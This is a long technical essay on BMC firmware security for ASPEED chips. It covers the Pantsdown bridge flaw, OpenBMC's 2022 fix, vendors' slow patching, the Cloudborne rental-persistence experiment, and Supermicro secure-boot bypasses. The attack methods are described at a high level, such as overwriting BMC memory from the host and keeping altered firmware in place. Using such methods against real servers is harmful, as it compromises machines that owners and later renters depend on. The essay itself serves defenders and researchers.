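By 2022 OpenBMC had two branches of U-Boot's code, an older one based on the July 2016 release and a newer one based on the April 2019 release and ASPEED's development kit. Jeffery's option existed only on the older branch. In *add CONFIG_ASPEED_ENABLE_BACKDOORS* (2022), Zev Weiss reported that the newer branch left the routes open on the AST2400 and AST2500, with "no easy way to turn them off". A server maker who moved to the newer branch would have lost the protection unless its engineers carried the patch across.

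Makers on OpenBMC's older branch could use a fix from July 2018, and at least some did. Bao's flashing program failed in 2019 because OpenBMC had closed the P2A bridge, and Feist's system lost KCS a month later. But the fix was off by default and did not carry over to the newer code. OpenBMC did not have a safe default until 2022, more than three years after the disclosure.

Weiss's first draft, *add CONFIG_ASPEED_ISOLATE_BMC* (2022), posted on 14 April, was again optional and covered only the AST2500. Weiss had considered closing the routes by default but worried about breaking servers that relied on them. Joel Stanley, who later merged the patch, asked that U-Boot close the routes unless a builder deliberately reopened them. Stanley thought that, given what an accidentally open bridge could do, "we're doing the industry a favour by closing them off". The change would also make the older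 chips match the AST2600, on which ASPEED had closed the routes in silicon from revision A3. Weiss agreed and added the AST2400.

### The argument over exceptions

The second draft closed all the bridges by default but gave builders one option to reopen them all. Ryan Chen of ASPEED objected that nobody should be able to enable a backdoor, even knowingly. Weiss replied that the debug UART had been useful in development and that U-Boot already had another option unsuitable for finished products. Chen still wanted the option removed from the patch.

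No fixed Super I/O setting could suit all the systems involved. Weiss (2022) recalled in a message of 19 April that the ASRock boards he was working on needed Super I/O off for the host to start properly, whereas Ian Woloschin of Akamai had systems that used it. Woloschin (2022) replied that those systems almost certainly needed it to configure their serial ports.

This justified an exception for Super I/O but not for the debug UART, which was only a convenience for developers. Weiss's third version, *Disable backdoor interfaces* (2022), allowed both exceptions, and Chen objected again. Jeffery agreed that having no options would be ideal, but didn't want people to have to edit the code to get one route back, because the easiest edit would be to remove the whole patch, which would reopen every route.

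Jeffery's argument is strongest for Super I/O, because an owner whose server will not start properly has to do something. It is weaker for the debug UART, because a developer who wants it can keep a small private change, and Chen had reason to worry that a convenient option would end up in a finished product by mistake. But using that port requires access to its connector, so such a mistake would usually expose less than an open bridge on the host's side.

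Stanley would have preferred straps, so that each board's wiring could determine which routes stayed open, but the chips don't offer this for the routes as a group. He suggested hiding both exceptions behind a further option with a blunt warning. Weiss first thought this excessive, then recalled that some configuration menus show only a one-line summary, so a builder could enable an exception without seeing the warning. Weiss's final version therefore requires a builder to choose to see the "dangerous" options before selecting either exception.

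### What the final patch closes

The table shows the state in which the 2022 patch leaves each route on a board that uses it.

| Route | Default state | Can a builder keep it open? |
|---|---|---|
| P2A bridge, graphics device | Closed | No |
| BMC device, including its P2A bridge | Closed | No |
| X-DMA | Confined to graphics memory | No |
| LPC2AHB | Closed | No, though BMC software can turn it on later |
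| iLPC2AHB, writes | Closed | No |
| iLPC2AHB, reads | Closed, with Super I/O off | Yes, by keeping Super I/O |
| Debug UART (AST2500 only) | Closed | Yes |

Builds that keep Super I/O enabled still have the hardware flaw. Ryan Chen had told Weiss that other settings were enough to disable the LPC bridge while Super I/O stayed on. But Weiss's final warning to builders was that keeping Super I/O enabled gives the host read access to the BMC's entire address space, and the 2019 disclosure supports this.

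Weiss tested the patch on an AST2500 and on an AST2400 board with no host. Stanley then ran culvert on QEMU emulations of both chips. Before the patch, the P2A bridge allowed writes to the entire address space and X-DMA was unrestricted. After it, the bridge and Super I/O were disabled and X-DMA was restricted. Stanley had not checked in detail whether QEMU reproduced the chips' power-on settings, so the test was better evidence that the patch changed the right settings than of how a real server would behave.

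Weiss's 2022 patch may be slightly incomplete on the AST2400. Jeffery's 2018 code placed two memory restrictions, one for PCIe and one for X-DMA, at different register positions on the AST2400 and AST2500. Weiss's patch used the AST2500's positions for both chips. If Jeffery's positions were right, the patch still confines X-DMA on the AST2400, because one of the positions it sets is the AST2400's X-DMA position, but it misses the separate PCIe restriction. This probably matters little while the P2A bridges are closed.

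Stanley merged the patch on 9 May 2022, 25 days after Weiss's first draft and before Woloschin had tested the Super I/O exception on the systems that had prompted it. The patch added only 200 lines, many adapted from Jeffery's earlier work. The main obstacles had been finding someone to port the code and getting the developers to accept that a safer default might break some servers, rather than writing the code itself.

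### The limits of a repair in firmware

On a board that needs neither exception, the patch closes all the known routes from the host while the BMC is running normally. Although the default is set in silicon, the owner can apply the patch without replacing the chip or opening the server. The patch took little work once developers agreed to make it.

However, firmware cannot change the chip's power-up state, so the gap after a System Reset remains. The 2022 patch leaves the choice of watchdog reset mode to other software, so board makers must still avoid System Reset. Firmware also cannot separate the serial-port settings from the bridge's reads, because the two are tied together in the silicon.

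The new default also applies only to machines that use U-Boot's common board set-up function, as Stanley warned in the OpenBMC commit *Disable backdoor interfaces* (2022). A server model with its own version of that function does not get the fix unless its maintainers add it. AMI's and Supermicro's firmware needed separate repairs. Even on a supported model, the manufacturer has to build a new image and the owner has to install it. If the owner later returns to an older image without the fix, the bridges are open again the next time the BMC starts.

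## Servers left open after disclosure: Quanta, Gigabyte and rented machines

Owners of AST2500 servers usually depend on the manufacturer for firmware that closes the bridges. In 2021 Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware, tested whether Quanta Cloud Technology (QCT), the server business of the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta, had supplied such firmware. Its researchers installed the newest firmware from QCT's website on a QuantaGrid D52B rack server. According to Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown*, the server's AST2500 ran a version of AMI's BMC firmware, and the host could still read and write the BMC's memory.

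The firmware package was dated 23 April 2019, three months after the disclosure, and contained BMC version 4.55.00. QCT had published nothing newer for this model by the time of the test, so an owner who had installed every public update would still have had an exposed BMC.

The researchers started with root access on the host. Using a test tool that the flaw's discoverers had published, they copied the BMC's memory and located the program that serves the BMC's web page. They overwrote part of that program in memory with their own code, which ran with full rights on the BMC when someone next opened the page. They didn't need a BMC password. Restarting the BMC would have removed this code, but anyone with this level of access could also have rewritten the flash.

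Eclypsium tested a single server, but the firmware package covers three versions of the D52B, so all three were probably open. Eclypsium also counted more than 90 catalogued vulnerabilities in the same model's Linux-based BMC firmware. Closing the bridges would have removed the easiest way into the BMC from the host, but the BMC would still have been unsafe.

### A repair available on request

Eclypsium reported its findings to QCT on 7 October 2021. QCT gave customers a patch privately on 15 April 2022, according to The Hacker News' *BMC Vulnerability* (2022), and Eclypsium published its research in late May. QCT had told Eclypsium that it would not put the new firmware on its public website.

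In its own short notice on 30 May, QCT (2022) said it had followed ASPEED's advice and changed registers in the chip to disable "all SoCFlash interfaces", meaning the routes that ASPEED's flashing program uses. Firmware for the D52B was available "upon customers' request". The fix was a change of settings, like the one OpenBMC had adopted in July 2018, and it reached QCT's customers 39 months after the disclosure.

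QCT added that the change did not affect normal functions. This leaves some doubt about whether the Super I/O bridge is fully closed, because the only complete way to stop reads through it also removes the host's serial-port settings. QCT did not say whether its firmware blocks those reads or only the writes that a flashing program needs.

An owner who has never heard of the flaw has no reason to ask for the firmware. SecurityWeek's *QCT Servers Affected by ‘Pantsdown’ BMC Vulnerability* noted that nobody outside QCT knew how many customers had installed it. The number of servers at risk is also uncertain. Eclypsium's *QCT & Pantsdown* cites a 2018 Gartner report that found Quanta's servers mainly in the data centres of large consumer internet companies, but adds that Eclypsium did not know whether those companies still relied on them. Customers of that size may also write their own BMC firmware,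 in which case QCT's public package reveals little about their machines.

### How other makers responded

John Loucaides, a vice president at Eclypsium, told SC Media that each development team had built the ASPEED chip into its servers differently. A server was open unless its team had locked the chip down "for that model with this version of firmware". Manufacturers and careful owners therefore had to test each model separately. In ZDNet's *Some QCT servers vulnerable to 'Pantsdown' flaw say security researchers*, Loucaides said that some of Eclypsium's partners had run its tests on other models and found the same problem, and that nobody was likely to have a complete list of affected models.

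IBM was among the quickest to fix the flaw, partly because its own engineers had found it. AusCERT's *ESB-2019.0834* (2019), an Australian emergency response team's reissue of IBM's bulletin, lists fixed firmware for three POWER9 server lines by 14 March 2019.

Gigabyte needed longer because it used firmware from two suppliers. GIGABYTE's *ASPEED AST2400 & AST2500 Security Vunerabilities (CVE-2019-6260)* (2019) lists repaired versions of AMI's firmware and of Vertiv's. Vertiv's is a fourth affected family, in addition to the three the finders had named. Gigabyte told owners to update the host's start-up firmware as well. In September 2019 it added a warning that Debian 8, Red Hat 7.3 and CentOS 6.9 failed to install on servers with the new BMC firmware. They failed because the old Linux display driver still needed the P2A bridge. Gigabyte advised owners to start the installer with the graphics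 driver's display modes turned off.

Supermicro still had an out-of-date advisory on its website in July 2026. Its text promises information about fixes and links to a table of affected X10 and X11 products, although Supermicro had released repairs years earlier. Thomas-Krenn's *IPMI Security Updates*, a table that a German server seller keeps for its customers, gives the first safe firmware version for each family of Supermicro boards:

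| Supermicro boards | First version that closes CVE-2019-6260 |
|---|---|
| X10 | 3.80 |
| X11 with AST2400 | 1.54 |
| X11 with AST2500 | 1.65 |
| H11 | 1.46 |
| H12 (H12SSW models) | 3.03 |
| X9 | Not affected; no ASPEED chip |

The file name of a later X10 version includes the date 15 November 2019, so the X10 fix had come out by then. A Supermicro owner who read only the text of the official advisory could conclude that no fix existed.

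NetApp published an advisory on 14 March 2019 but announced its first repaired firmware only in November, almost ten months after the disclosure. It did not list three of its server models (the H610C, H610S and H615C) as affected until February 2020, and their owners then waited seven more months for a fix. The advisory offers no workaround. These dates, from NetApp's own revision history, contradict SC Media's report that the company had "addressed the problem immediately".

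By the end of 2020, the other makers had repaired most of the products they listed, while QCT had published nothing. QCT's delay was unusually long, but slow and partial repairs were common. Companies that bought the same chip also had no shared process to alert them all to test it. SC Media's article attributes part of the problem to a habit of treating firmware updates as optional, and Loucaides recalled release notes that advised owners not to install the updates unless something was wrong.

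### A Gigabyte board in 2024

A case from the OpenBMC mailing list shows how the bridges behave on a board that its maker had fixed. In May 2024 Johannes Truschnigg wanted to replace Gigabyte's AMI firmware with OpenBMC on his MC12-LE0 board, which has an AST2500. The boot program was dated 12 March 2024, so the firmware was recent.

Truschnigg had run culvert, the public test program for the bridges, on the board in its original state. In *OpenBMC replacing AMI AST2500 BMC fw on Gigabyte MC12-LE0*, he recalled that it found only the Super I/O bridge open and marked it "Restricted", which for that bridge means that the firmware blocks writes but not reads. If his recollection is right, then five years after the disclosure, Gigabyte's firmware kept the host from altering the BMC but still let it read the BMC's memory. He posted no record of that scan, so the evidence for this read access is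 weak.

He then damaged the BMC's firmware by accident. While he was trying to boot an OpenBMC kernel without installing it, the kernel failed, and U-Boot restarted and overwrote part of its own flash. The BMC no longer started properly. When Truschnigg ran culvert again from the host, the P2A bridge was open with every region writable, and the Super I/O bridge was open too. Jeffery offered what he called an educated guess that the damaged U-Boot stopped before it reached the instructions that close the bridges, so the chip stayed in its power-on state.

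The open bridges let Truschnigg install new firmware. At first culvert could not read the flash, and it worked only after he ran Gigabyte's own flashing program, for reasons neither man had established. He then wrote OpenBMC to the flash from the host and verified it in about four and a half minutes. He had root access on the host and did not need a working BMC or a BMC password. The BMC started the new software even though Gigabyte had not supplied it, so no signature check blocked it.

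OpenBMC's web page and remote login worked, but the BMC could not manage the host, which would not switch on. OpenBMC needs a description of each board's wiring, and nobody had written one for this board. Two days later Truschnigg got the host to start by switching one of the BMC's output pins by hand.

Another run of culvert from the host found Super I/O off and the P2A bridge closed. Jeffery confirmed that OpenBMC had disabled every hardware route that culvert tries. He expected Gigabyte's flashing program to fail from then on, though Truschnigg had not yet tested this. OpenBMC had also closed the route Truschnigg had used to install it. To go back to Gigabyte's firmware, he would have to reopen a bridge from the BMC's side or connect equipment directly to the flash chip, which was soldered to the board. He had ordered some equipment for this.

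An intruder could not simply repeat this on a healthy board. Truschnigg opened the bridges by breaking U-Boot from the BMC's own console, and anyone who can use that console already controls the BMC. His experience confirms that the protection on an AST2500 depends on its boot program running correctly. He also used the open bridges to revive a BMC that he had broken.

### Why renting makes the flaw worse

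Bare-metal customers get root access to the host, so the bridge flaw mainly endangers whoever rents the machine next. A malicious customer could rent a server briefly, change its BMC firmware through an open bridge and return it. The provider's usual disk clean-up would leave that change in place, and the previous customer could still restart, watch or reinstall the host while the new customer was using it.

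A rented virtual machine shares a physical server with others, and its operating system has no direct access to the server's buses. An attacker who rents one must therefore escape from it before reaching the BMC. Eclypsium warned that an attacker who escaped could attack the firmware beneath every customer's virtual machine on that server, but considered this harder than changing firmware on bare metal.

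### The Cloudborne experiment

Eclypsium had tested part of the bare-metal threat before it looked at QCT. In 2018 its researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer service, later part of IBM Cloud. They chose a data centre that seemed to have few machines of one type, to improve their chance of getting the same machine twice. The server was made by Supermicro and had Supermicro's latest BMC firmware.

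The researchers noted the serial numbers and made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, flipping a single bit in a comment in a text file. They installed the altered image with the ordinary firmware update tool and added a BMC user with administrator rights. Then they gave the server back and kept making new rental requests from a different account until they received the same machine, which they recognised by its serial number.

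IBM's process for reclaiming servers had removed the extra user but left the altered firmware in place. It also had not changed the BMC's root password or erased the BMC's logs, so a new customer could learn something about the previous one from the logs. Eclypsium named the problem Cloudborne.

The experiment showed that a change to BMC firmware could persist from one rental to the next on a commercial service. It used one server and a harmless change, and no other customer received the altered machine. Eclypsium told Tech Monitor that other providers were probably vulnerable too, but its published experiment covered only IBM.

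Cloudborne worked because the BMC accepted altered firmware through its normal update route and IBM did not reinstall that firmware between customers. The researchers never used ASPEED's bridges, so Cloudborne is not evidence about them, although news reports often mention the two together. The server may well have had open bridges too, since its firmware version, 3.72, fits Supermicro's X10 boards, which have the AST2400 and became safe only with version 3.80. But Eclypsium did not test for open bridges, and it sent IBM its first report in September 2018, four months before the bridge flaw became public.

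Open bridges would make the same attack harder to prevent. A BMC that checks the signature of each update would have rejected Eclypsium's altered image, but a customer could use an open bridge to write directly to the flash and bypass that check. Moore reports that bare-metal providers disable KCS, the host's message channel to the BMC. This blocks one route to the ordinary update tool, but providers have to close the bridges separately.

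### IBM's reply

According to Eclypsium's timeline, IBM acknowledged the first report within four days. When the researchers asked again in October, IBM told them to resubmit the report through web forms. They sent another message in November and heard nothing back. IBM responded publicly on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium published.

Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019) reproduces IBM's statement. IBM confirmed that an attacker could overwrite the firmware of some models and then attack the server's next user. The company had begun to reinstall every BMC's firmware, erase the logs and create new passwords between customers. It also kept each customer's BMCs on a separate private network, which limits how far an intruder could move between BMCs.

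IBM rated the problem as low severity, as SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server’s BMC component* reported, and argued that a BMC has little processing power and memory. Eclypsium disagreed and scored it 9.3 out of 10 because it counted a changed scope, which the published scores for the bridge flaw leave out. The researchers pointed out that a BMC needs little power to do harm, because its job is to control the host and it can send data to an outside network. Eclypsium's argument is stronger, because even a slow processor can restart a server from an image the attacker chooses.

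Reinstalling the firmware is a sound remedy if the provider can confirm that it worked. An altered BMC might report that it installed the official image while keeping its own. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in 2021 on HPE management controllers, faked firmware updates in this way and stayed in place. A provider can avoid relying on the BMC's report by writing the flash with separate equipment and reading it back. The provider could also write the flash from the host through an open bridge, but an intruder who controls the BMC can close the bridge first.

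### Evidence of real attacks

In its report on QCT, Eclypsium wrote that "exploits already exist in the wild". This could mean that programs that exploit the flaw are in circulation or that attackers have used them against victims. Such programs are certainly in circulation, since culvert is public and can rewrite a BMC's flash. Eclypsium gave no example of attackers using the flaw against a victim. It mentioned iLOBleed in the same passage, but that software infected HPE's iLO 4 controllers, which are not ASPEED chips.

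OpenCVE records that the flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because attackers can use a BMC flaw for years without it appearing there. Moore dates the catalogue's first entry for a BMC flaw, one in AMI's firmware, to 25 June 2025. By then, attackers had already used a flaw in HPE's controllers that became public in 2017, and iLOBleed had been known for four years.

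Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2019-6260* gives the flaw a 3.6 percent probability of exploitation, close to OpenCVE's figure and higher than that of roughly 88 percent of other vulnerabilities. Such statistical forecasts are inconclusive because they depend on attacks that someone has noticed, and attacks through a bridge are hard to notice.

Eclypsium's test and Truschnigg's board provide good evidence that the attack works, but there is no publicly documented case of a criminal or a government using it. The flaw may have seen little use because an attacker with root on a host often has simpler options, including the ordinary message channel. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

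### What Moore's surveys measure

Moore's 2026 research includes two surveys of remote-management devices, most of them BMCs. One covered 126,151 devices on the public internet, 22 percent of which were decoys set up to attract attackers. The other covered 130,448 devices on company networks. Moore concluded that an attacker without a password could easily exploit about 23 percent of the devices on the internet and 29 percent of those on company networks.

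These percentages do not measure the bridge flaw. Moore's program sends messages to a device over the network and examines the replies, so it finds faults in network services such as login procedures and web pages. It cannot detect open bridges in a BMC, because the host reaches them over buses on the circuit board.

The surveys can't easily provide an indirect estimate either. Someone could identify Supermicro boards over the network and compare their firmware with the versions in Thomas-Krenn's table, but only 900 devices on the internet answered the standard query that returns a firmware version before login. A proper count would require running a program like culvert on each server, with the owner's permission. Nobody has published such a count, so the number of AST2400 and AST2500 servers with open bridges is unknown.

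Moore did find a related fault in Supermicro's X11 boards with the AST2500. A management command in their firmware lets a BMC administrator read and write any address in the BMC over the network. This gives the same access as an open bridge but requires an administrator's password. The fault is in Supermicro's software, so it would need a separate repair even after an owner had closed every bridge on the board.

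## The AST2600: bridges switched off and optional secure boot

Buying newer servers does not by itself get rid of the bridges. Patches to OpenBMC's version of the Linux kernel show that the AST2600 still contains at least two of them, LPC2AHB and the X-DMA engine, and that software on the BMC can switch them on. The AST2600 is absent from *CVE-2019-6260* and from the National Vulnerability Database, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because the finders of the flaw had not examined it.

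### What keeps the bridges closed

ASPEED restricted LPC2AHB, the bridge for the host's start-up firmware, in the AST2600's hardware. Stanley explained in March 2020 that the bridge can reach only flash memory by default, whereas on the older chips it could reach the whole address space. The BMC's software must set an extra bit before the host can use the bridge to reach anything else.

IBM's servers needed the wider reach, so Stanley changed the kernel to set that bit whenever a program on the BMC requests the bridge. Jeffery, who reviewed the patch, suggested setting the bit only for boards declared to need it. Stanley kept the automatic setting because existing programs probably relied on the older chips' behaviour. A board that uses the bridge with this kernel therefore loses the AST2600's safer default, even if it only needs to share flash.

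ASPEED later added a second barrier in its boot program. In June 2021, Stanley reported that version 00.04.00 of the company's U-Boot development kit began switching off some devices through a register in the chip. IBM's Rainier, a server with Power10 processors, needed two of them, LPC2AHB and X-DMA. Stanley's patches let the BMC's kernel switch both back on. LPC2AHB stays off until a program requests it, but X-DMA becomes available as soon as its driver starts.

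So in mid-2021 ASPEED still relied on U-Boot to close these two routes, as OpenBMC had done on the older chips. In April 2022, Stanley wrote that ASPEED had closed them in silicon from revision A3 of the AST2600. Weiss's description of closing the routes on the AST2400 and AST2500 "as is done on ast2600" was therefore fair. The help text in Weiss's second draft also describes the routes as disabled "unconditionally" on the AST2600. This is true only of U-Boot, which gives its builders no option to leave them open. Linux can reopen at least two of them after U-Boot has finished.

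An AST2600 from before revision A3 still depends on its firmware to switch off the bridges, and some may be open if its U-Boot is older than version 00.04.00. ASPEED's flashing program, socflash, supports the AST2600, which suggests at least some boards had a bridge it could use.

Revision A3 also removes the gap that follows a System Reset on the AST2500. If the routes are closed at power-on, an intruder gains nothing by restarting the BMC. The host can't reopen them because the registers that control them are in the BMC's address space, which the host can't write to while every route is closed. The main remaining risk is BMC firmware that reopens a route for a good reason but gives the host more access than it needs.

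### The chain of signatures

Closed bridges keep the host out of the BMC's memory, but an intruder may still be able to change the BMC's flash, for example through a faulty update program or with equipment attached to the flash chip. The AST2600 adds secure boot, which can stop altered firmware from starting. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* (Engel, 2019) describes IBM's design for using it, which IBM's Rainier team built into OpenBMC.

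Secure boot depends on digital signatures. The firmware's maker calculates a hash of the firmware (a short number that changes if any part of the firmware changes) and signs it with a private key. The matching public key can confirm the signature but cannot produce a new one, so it doesn't need to be secret.

Jeffery described the sequence on the AST2600 while correcting the minutes that Reynolds (2022), in *Security Working Group meeting*, had sent to the OpenBMC mailing list:

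1. Code fixed in the chip copies the SPL, the small first stage of U-Boot, from flash into memory inside the chip. It then checks the SPL's signature against public keys in the OTP memory.
2. The SPL loads the rest of U-Boot into main memory and checks it with keys that are part of the SPL.
3. U-Boot loads the Linux kernel and checks it with keys that are part of U-Boot.
4. The kernel finds the file system that holds the BMC's programs and checks that nobody has altered it.

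The fixed code and the OTP keys together are the root of trust. Nothing checks them, so the scheme works only if nobody can change them. The later keys need no special memory because each is inside firmware that the previous stage has already checked. If an intruder swaps the key inside U-Boot, the SPL rejects the altered U-Boot.

In February 2022, OpenBMC had not settled on a method for the fourth step. Linux offers two tools for it. The dm-verity tool checks a read-only file system against stored hashes, and the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can require a valid signature on every program before it runs. Jeffery considered dm-verity simpler but hard to use on a BMC whose files change while it is running. Without either tool, a BMC checks its kernel but not its programs, so an intruder could alter the web server without touching the kernel.

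Engel's design also has a place for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that records the hash of each boot stage as it starts. The record doesn't stop altered firmware from running, but it lets another computer find out afterwards what ran.

The TPM is optional unless the board lets its owner install new keys. On such a board, the key for checking U-Boot is in a small memory chip that accepts changes only when someone moves a jumper. The owner can then run their own U-Boot and Linux but cannot change the keys that check the SPL, so the server's maker keeps control of the first stage.

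OpenBMC added signing of the SPL, the first link in the chain of trust, after it supported the later links. According to Jeffery, by February 2022 the SPL could check U-Boot, and U-Boot could check the kernel, on boards whose makers had enabled signing. The tool for signing the SPL was in OpenBMC's code, but related patches, including the OTP settings for IBM's Power10 server, were still under review. A note published with Engel's design in 2024 dates SPL signing to 2023 and to OpenBMC release 2.13. The two accounts differ by about a year, perhaps because Jeffery describes work in progress and the note describes a finished feature. In either case, the AST2600 had been on sale for some years before OpenBMC fully supported its root of trust.

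### What the factory has to do

Secure boot on an AST2600 does nothing until someone programs the chip's OTP memory. The table lists each step that Engel's design requires before a server ships and the likely result of skipping it.

| Step | If nobody does it |
|---|---|
| Write the production public keys to OTP memory | The chip has no trustworthy key for checking the SPL |
| Enable secure boot | The chip runs any SPL it finds in flash |
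| Disable the development keys | Anyone with the development private key can sign an SPL that the chip accepts |
| Write-protect the OTP memory | Software on the BMC may be able to change settings or add a key |
| Install production keys for U-Boot and Linux | Anyone with the development private key can sign those later stages |

Programmers need development keys because they build new firmware many times a day and can't send each version to whoever guards the production key. Engel describes the development key pair as well known, so a signature made with it offers no protection. The chip always tries the production key and can be set to try a development key as well. A maker can disable the development key permanently in OTP memory or by how it wires a pin.

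The design also lets a maker control secure boot itself with a jumper, but only where physical attacks are not a concern. Another optional jumper can make the SPL and U-Boot skip their checks so an engineer can repair a broken BMC. Engel says the board's wiring must prevent the BMC from driving this second jumper's pin, because otherwise software could set the pin as if someone had moved the jumper.

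It is unclear who should carry out these steps. Reynolds's minutes name the BMC vendor, the board's manufacturer and the customer as possibilities. A server could pass through all three while each assumes that another has programmed the chip.

An owner can check for such an omission. OpenBMC's *aspeed-sbc.c* (2022), a kernel driver from IBM, reads whether secure boot is on, whether the OTP memory is protected and whether the chip used a "low-security" key. U-Boot also prints the secure boot mode and signature method at start-up, according to OpenBMC's change history. These reports are enough to catch a factory's mistake, but they come from the BMC's own firmware, so an intruder who already controls the BMC could fake them.

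### An altered image on two chips

Suppose two servers have the same AST2600 BMC and firmware, with signing enabled at every stage. The factory provisioned the first chip correctly but never enabled secure boot on the second. An intruder with full rights on both BMCs wants to keep that access after a restart, so they write an altered Linux kernel to each BMC's flash chip.

The altered kernel fails on both servers because U-Boot checks the kernel's signature, whatever the OTP settings are, and finds that it doesn't match. The intruder then alters U-Boot to skip this check. That also fails on both servers, because the SPL checks U-Boot.

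If the intruder also replaces the SPL, the second chip runs the new SPL without checking it. The new SPL accepts the altered U-Boot, which accepts the altered kernel, so the intruder regains control after every restart. The signature checks later in the chain give no lasting protection because the intruder can rewrite the code that performs them. A TPM would not reliably expose the change either, because in Engel's design the SPL records its own hash, and an altered SPL could record the hash of the original.

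On the first chip, the fixed code checks the new SPL against the keys in OTP memory and rejects it. According to Engel's test plan, the BMC should then start from a backup image. If the intruder has altered the backup too, it fails the same check, and the BMC should not start at all. The intruder can then no longer use the BMC, but the owner also has no remote management until someone repairs the flash.

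The intruder's one remaining option on the first chip is to install an old official image with a known vulnerability. The image has a genuine signature, so it passes a signature check. To stop this, the BMC must also refuse firmware older than a set version, which IBM's design does not require.

### After the BMC has started

Secure boot checks each stage only as it loads. It would not have prevented Eclypsium's attack on QCT's server, which changed a program already in the BMC's memory, but it could have stopped an intruder from making the change persist by rewriting the flash. IMA has the same limit because it checks programs only when they start.

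On an AST2600, a similar attack from the host requires an open bridge. The BMC is exposed if X-DMA can reach beyond the graphics memory or if the host has full access through LPC2AHB, even when every signature is valid. An owner therefore needs secure boot to protect the flash and closed bridges to protect the memory.

Secure boot also accepts official firmware that contains flaws, because a valid signature shows only who issued it. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of June 2026 describes a flaw in its BMC firmware that lets someone with administrator rights insert commands into the e-mail settings, and the BMC may then run them.

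### Supermicro's root of trust

Supermicro's security centre lists a "Silicon Root of Trust" for its X12, H12, X13 and H13 products. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, bypassed it on an X13SEM-F board using a flaw, CVE-2025-6198. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains that the BMC checks an uploaded firmware file using a table of the parts the signature covers, but the table is in the file itself. The researchers altered part of the Linux kernel, moved the original part to unused space and edited the table to point there. The signature still matched, so the BMC installed the file. The altered kernel then ran because the board checked only the SPL and U-Boot at start-up.

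Supermicro's specifications show that the X13SEM-F has an AST2600, but the fault was in Supermicro's code. The chip itself verifies only the SPL, and the board's U-Boot did not perform the kernel check in the third step of Jeffery's sequence. Supermicro had written this check into U-Boot for another product, the R12SPD-R, according to Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation*.

The R12SPD-R had a different problem, which matches one of the skipped factory steps. Its firmware accepted a signing key labelled "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST", and Binarly found the same key in firmware for 25 other models. Anyone who obtained the matching private key could sign firmware that these BMCs would boot. Binarly had not found the private key in circulation. It also had no server to examine, so it inferred from the firmware that the test key was probably in the OTP memory. Supermicro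 declined the report in July 2024, arguing in part that additional checks used production keys. CVE-2025-6198 weakens that argument because it shows the check on uploaded firmware could also fail.

Supermicro took a year to repair the update check. In January 2025, it fixed an earlier flaw of the same kind, which NVIDIA's researchers had found. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) recounts how Binarly bypassed that fix and then the next round of fixes. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that in the second bypass on the X13SEM-F, an altered kernel again ran on a real device. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2026 covers the last two flaws and reports no known malicious use. One of them also affects X11 boards, which have older ASPEED chips, so the AST2600's silicon cannot be the cause.

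On the X12STW-F, Binarly replaced the boot program with its own code, which ran. Supermicro's X12 boards generally have the AST2600, and a correctly provisioned chip should have rejected that code. This suggests that nobody had enabled the chip's secure boot on this board, or that its chain of checks was broken in some other way.

In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) reviewed the January 2026 fixes and concluded that they worked but had two weaknesses. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and on the X13SEM-F it had put the new check in an ordinary BMC program, although the old check ran in an isolated part of the system. An intruder with root on the BMC could therefore bypass the new check. Ivanov describes repairs to the update process but none to the start-up sequence. If U-Boot on the X13SEM-F still does not check the kernel, an intruder who can write to the flash without using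 the update process can still install a lasting change.

### Faults in the chip itself

None of these cases reveals a security flaw in the AST2600's silicon, but Jeffery and Stanley found an awkward design while working on LPC2AHB. The bit that widens the bridge's reach shares a register with several interrupt flags, which software clears by writing to them, so a programmer who handled the flags carelessly could change the bridge's setting by accident. Both men would have preferred ASPEED to keep the bit separate from the flags. This is a programming hazard more than a vulnerability, because only software that can already write to the BMC's registers can trigger it.

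The secure boot hardware itself is harder to judge. An attacker with physical access to the board might disturb the chip's power or clock as it checks a signature, hoping the processor skips the check. This attack, called fault injection, would defeat the root of trust directly if it worked, and code fixed in a chip is much harder to repair than U-Boot. The Supermicro research tested firmware and doesn't show how well the AST2600 would resist such an attack.

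Outsiders also have limited documentation. Reynolds believed that the AST2600's specifications were not public, and Michael Richardson, who attended the same meeting, understood that the details of its secure boot were under a non-disclosure agreement. Jeffery then pointed Richardson to a public ASPEED user guide with chapters on secure boot. The guide helps board makers set up the feature, but someone looking for mistakes in the silicon would need the chip's full specifications.

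## Separate protection hardware: the AST1060 and Caliptra in the AST2700

Secure boot on the AST2600 can reject an altered image but can't repair the contents of the flash chip. A second chip between the BMC and its flash, such as ASPEED's AST1060, can block unauthorised writes and restore a good copy. ASPEED's newest BMC, the AST2700, contains Caliptra, a root of trust whose design anyone can inspect.

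### Protection, detection and recovery

The AST1060 follows guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, on platform firmware resilience, which is the ability of a machine's built-in firmware to withstand tampering and recover from it. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) announced the final text, Special Publication 800-193, on 4 May. Earlier NIST guidance covered the host's start-up firmware, and the new guidelines extend to BMCs, network cards, disk controllers, graphics processors and power supplies.

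*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017, public draft) sets out three principles. Protection keeps firmware and important settings intact, for example by checking the signature on every update. Detection reveals that something has changed them. Recovery returns them to a good state. The draft calls a machine "resilient" only if every device it needs to work meets the guidelines for all three. A machine can earn the lesser label "protected" even if a device cannot repair the damage it detects. Such a device may simply warn the administrator or refuse to start. An AST2600 with correctly programmed secure boot but no good backup provides roughly this lesser level of protection.

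A device without its own root of trust can rely on another device for any of these functions. The draft requires that second device to meet the guidelines itself for whatever it does for the first. This is demanding, because the draft describes a root of trust as a component whose "misbehavior cannot be detected".

### What the AST1060 checks before the BMC starts

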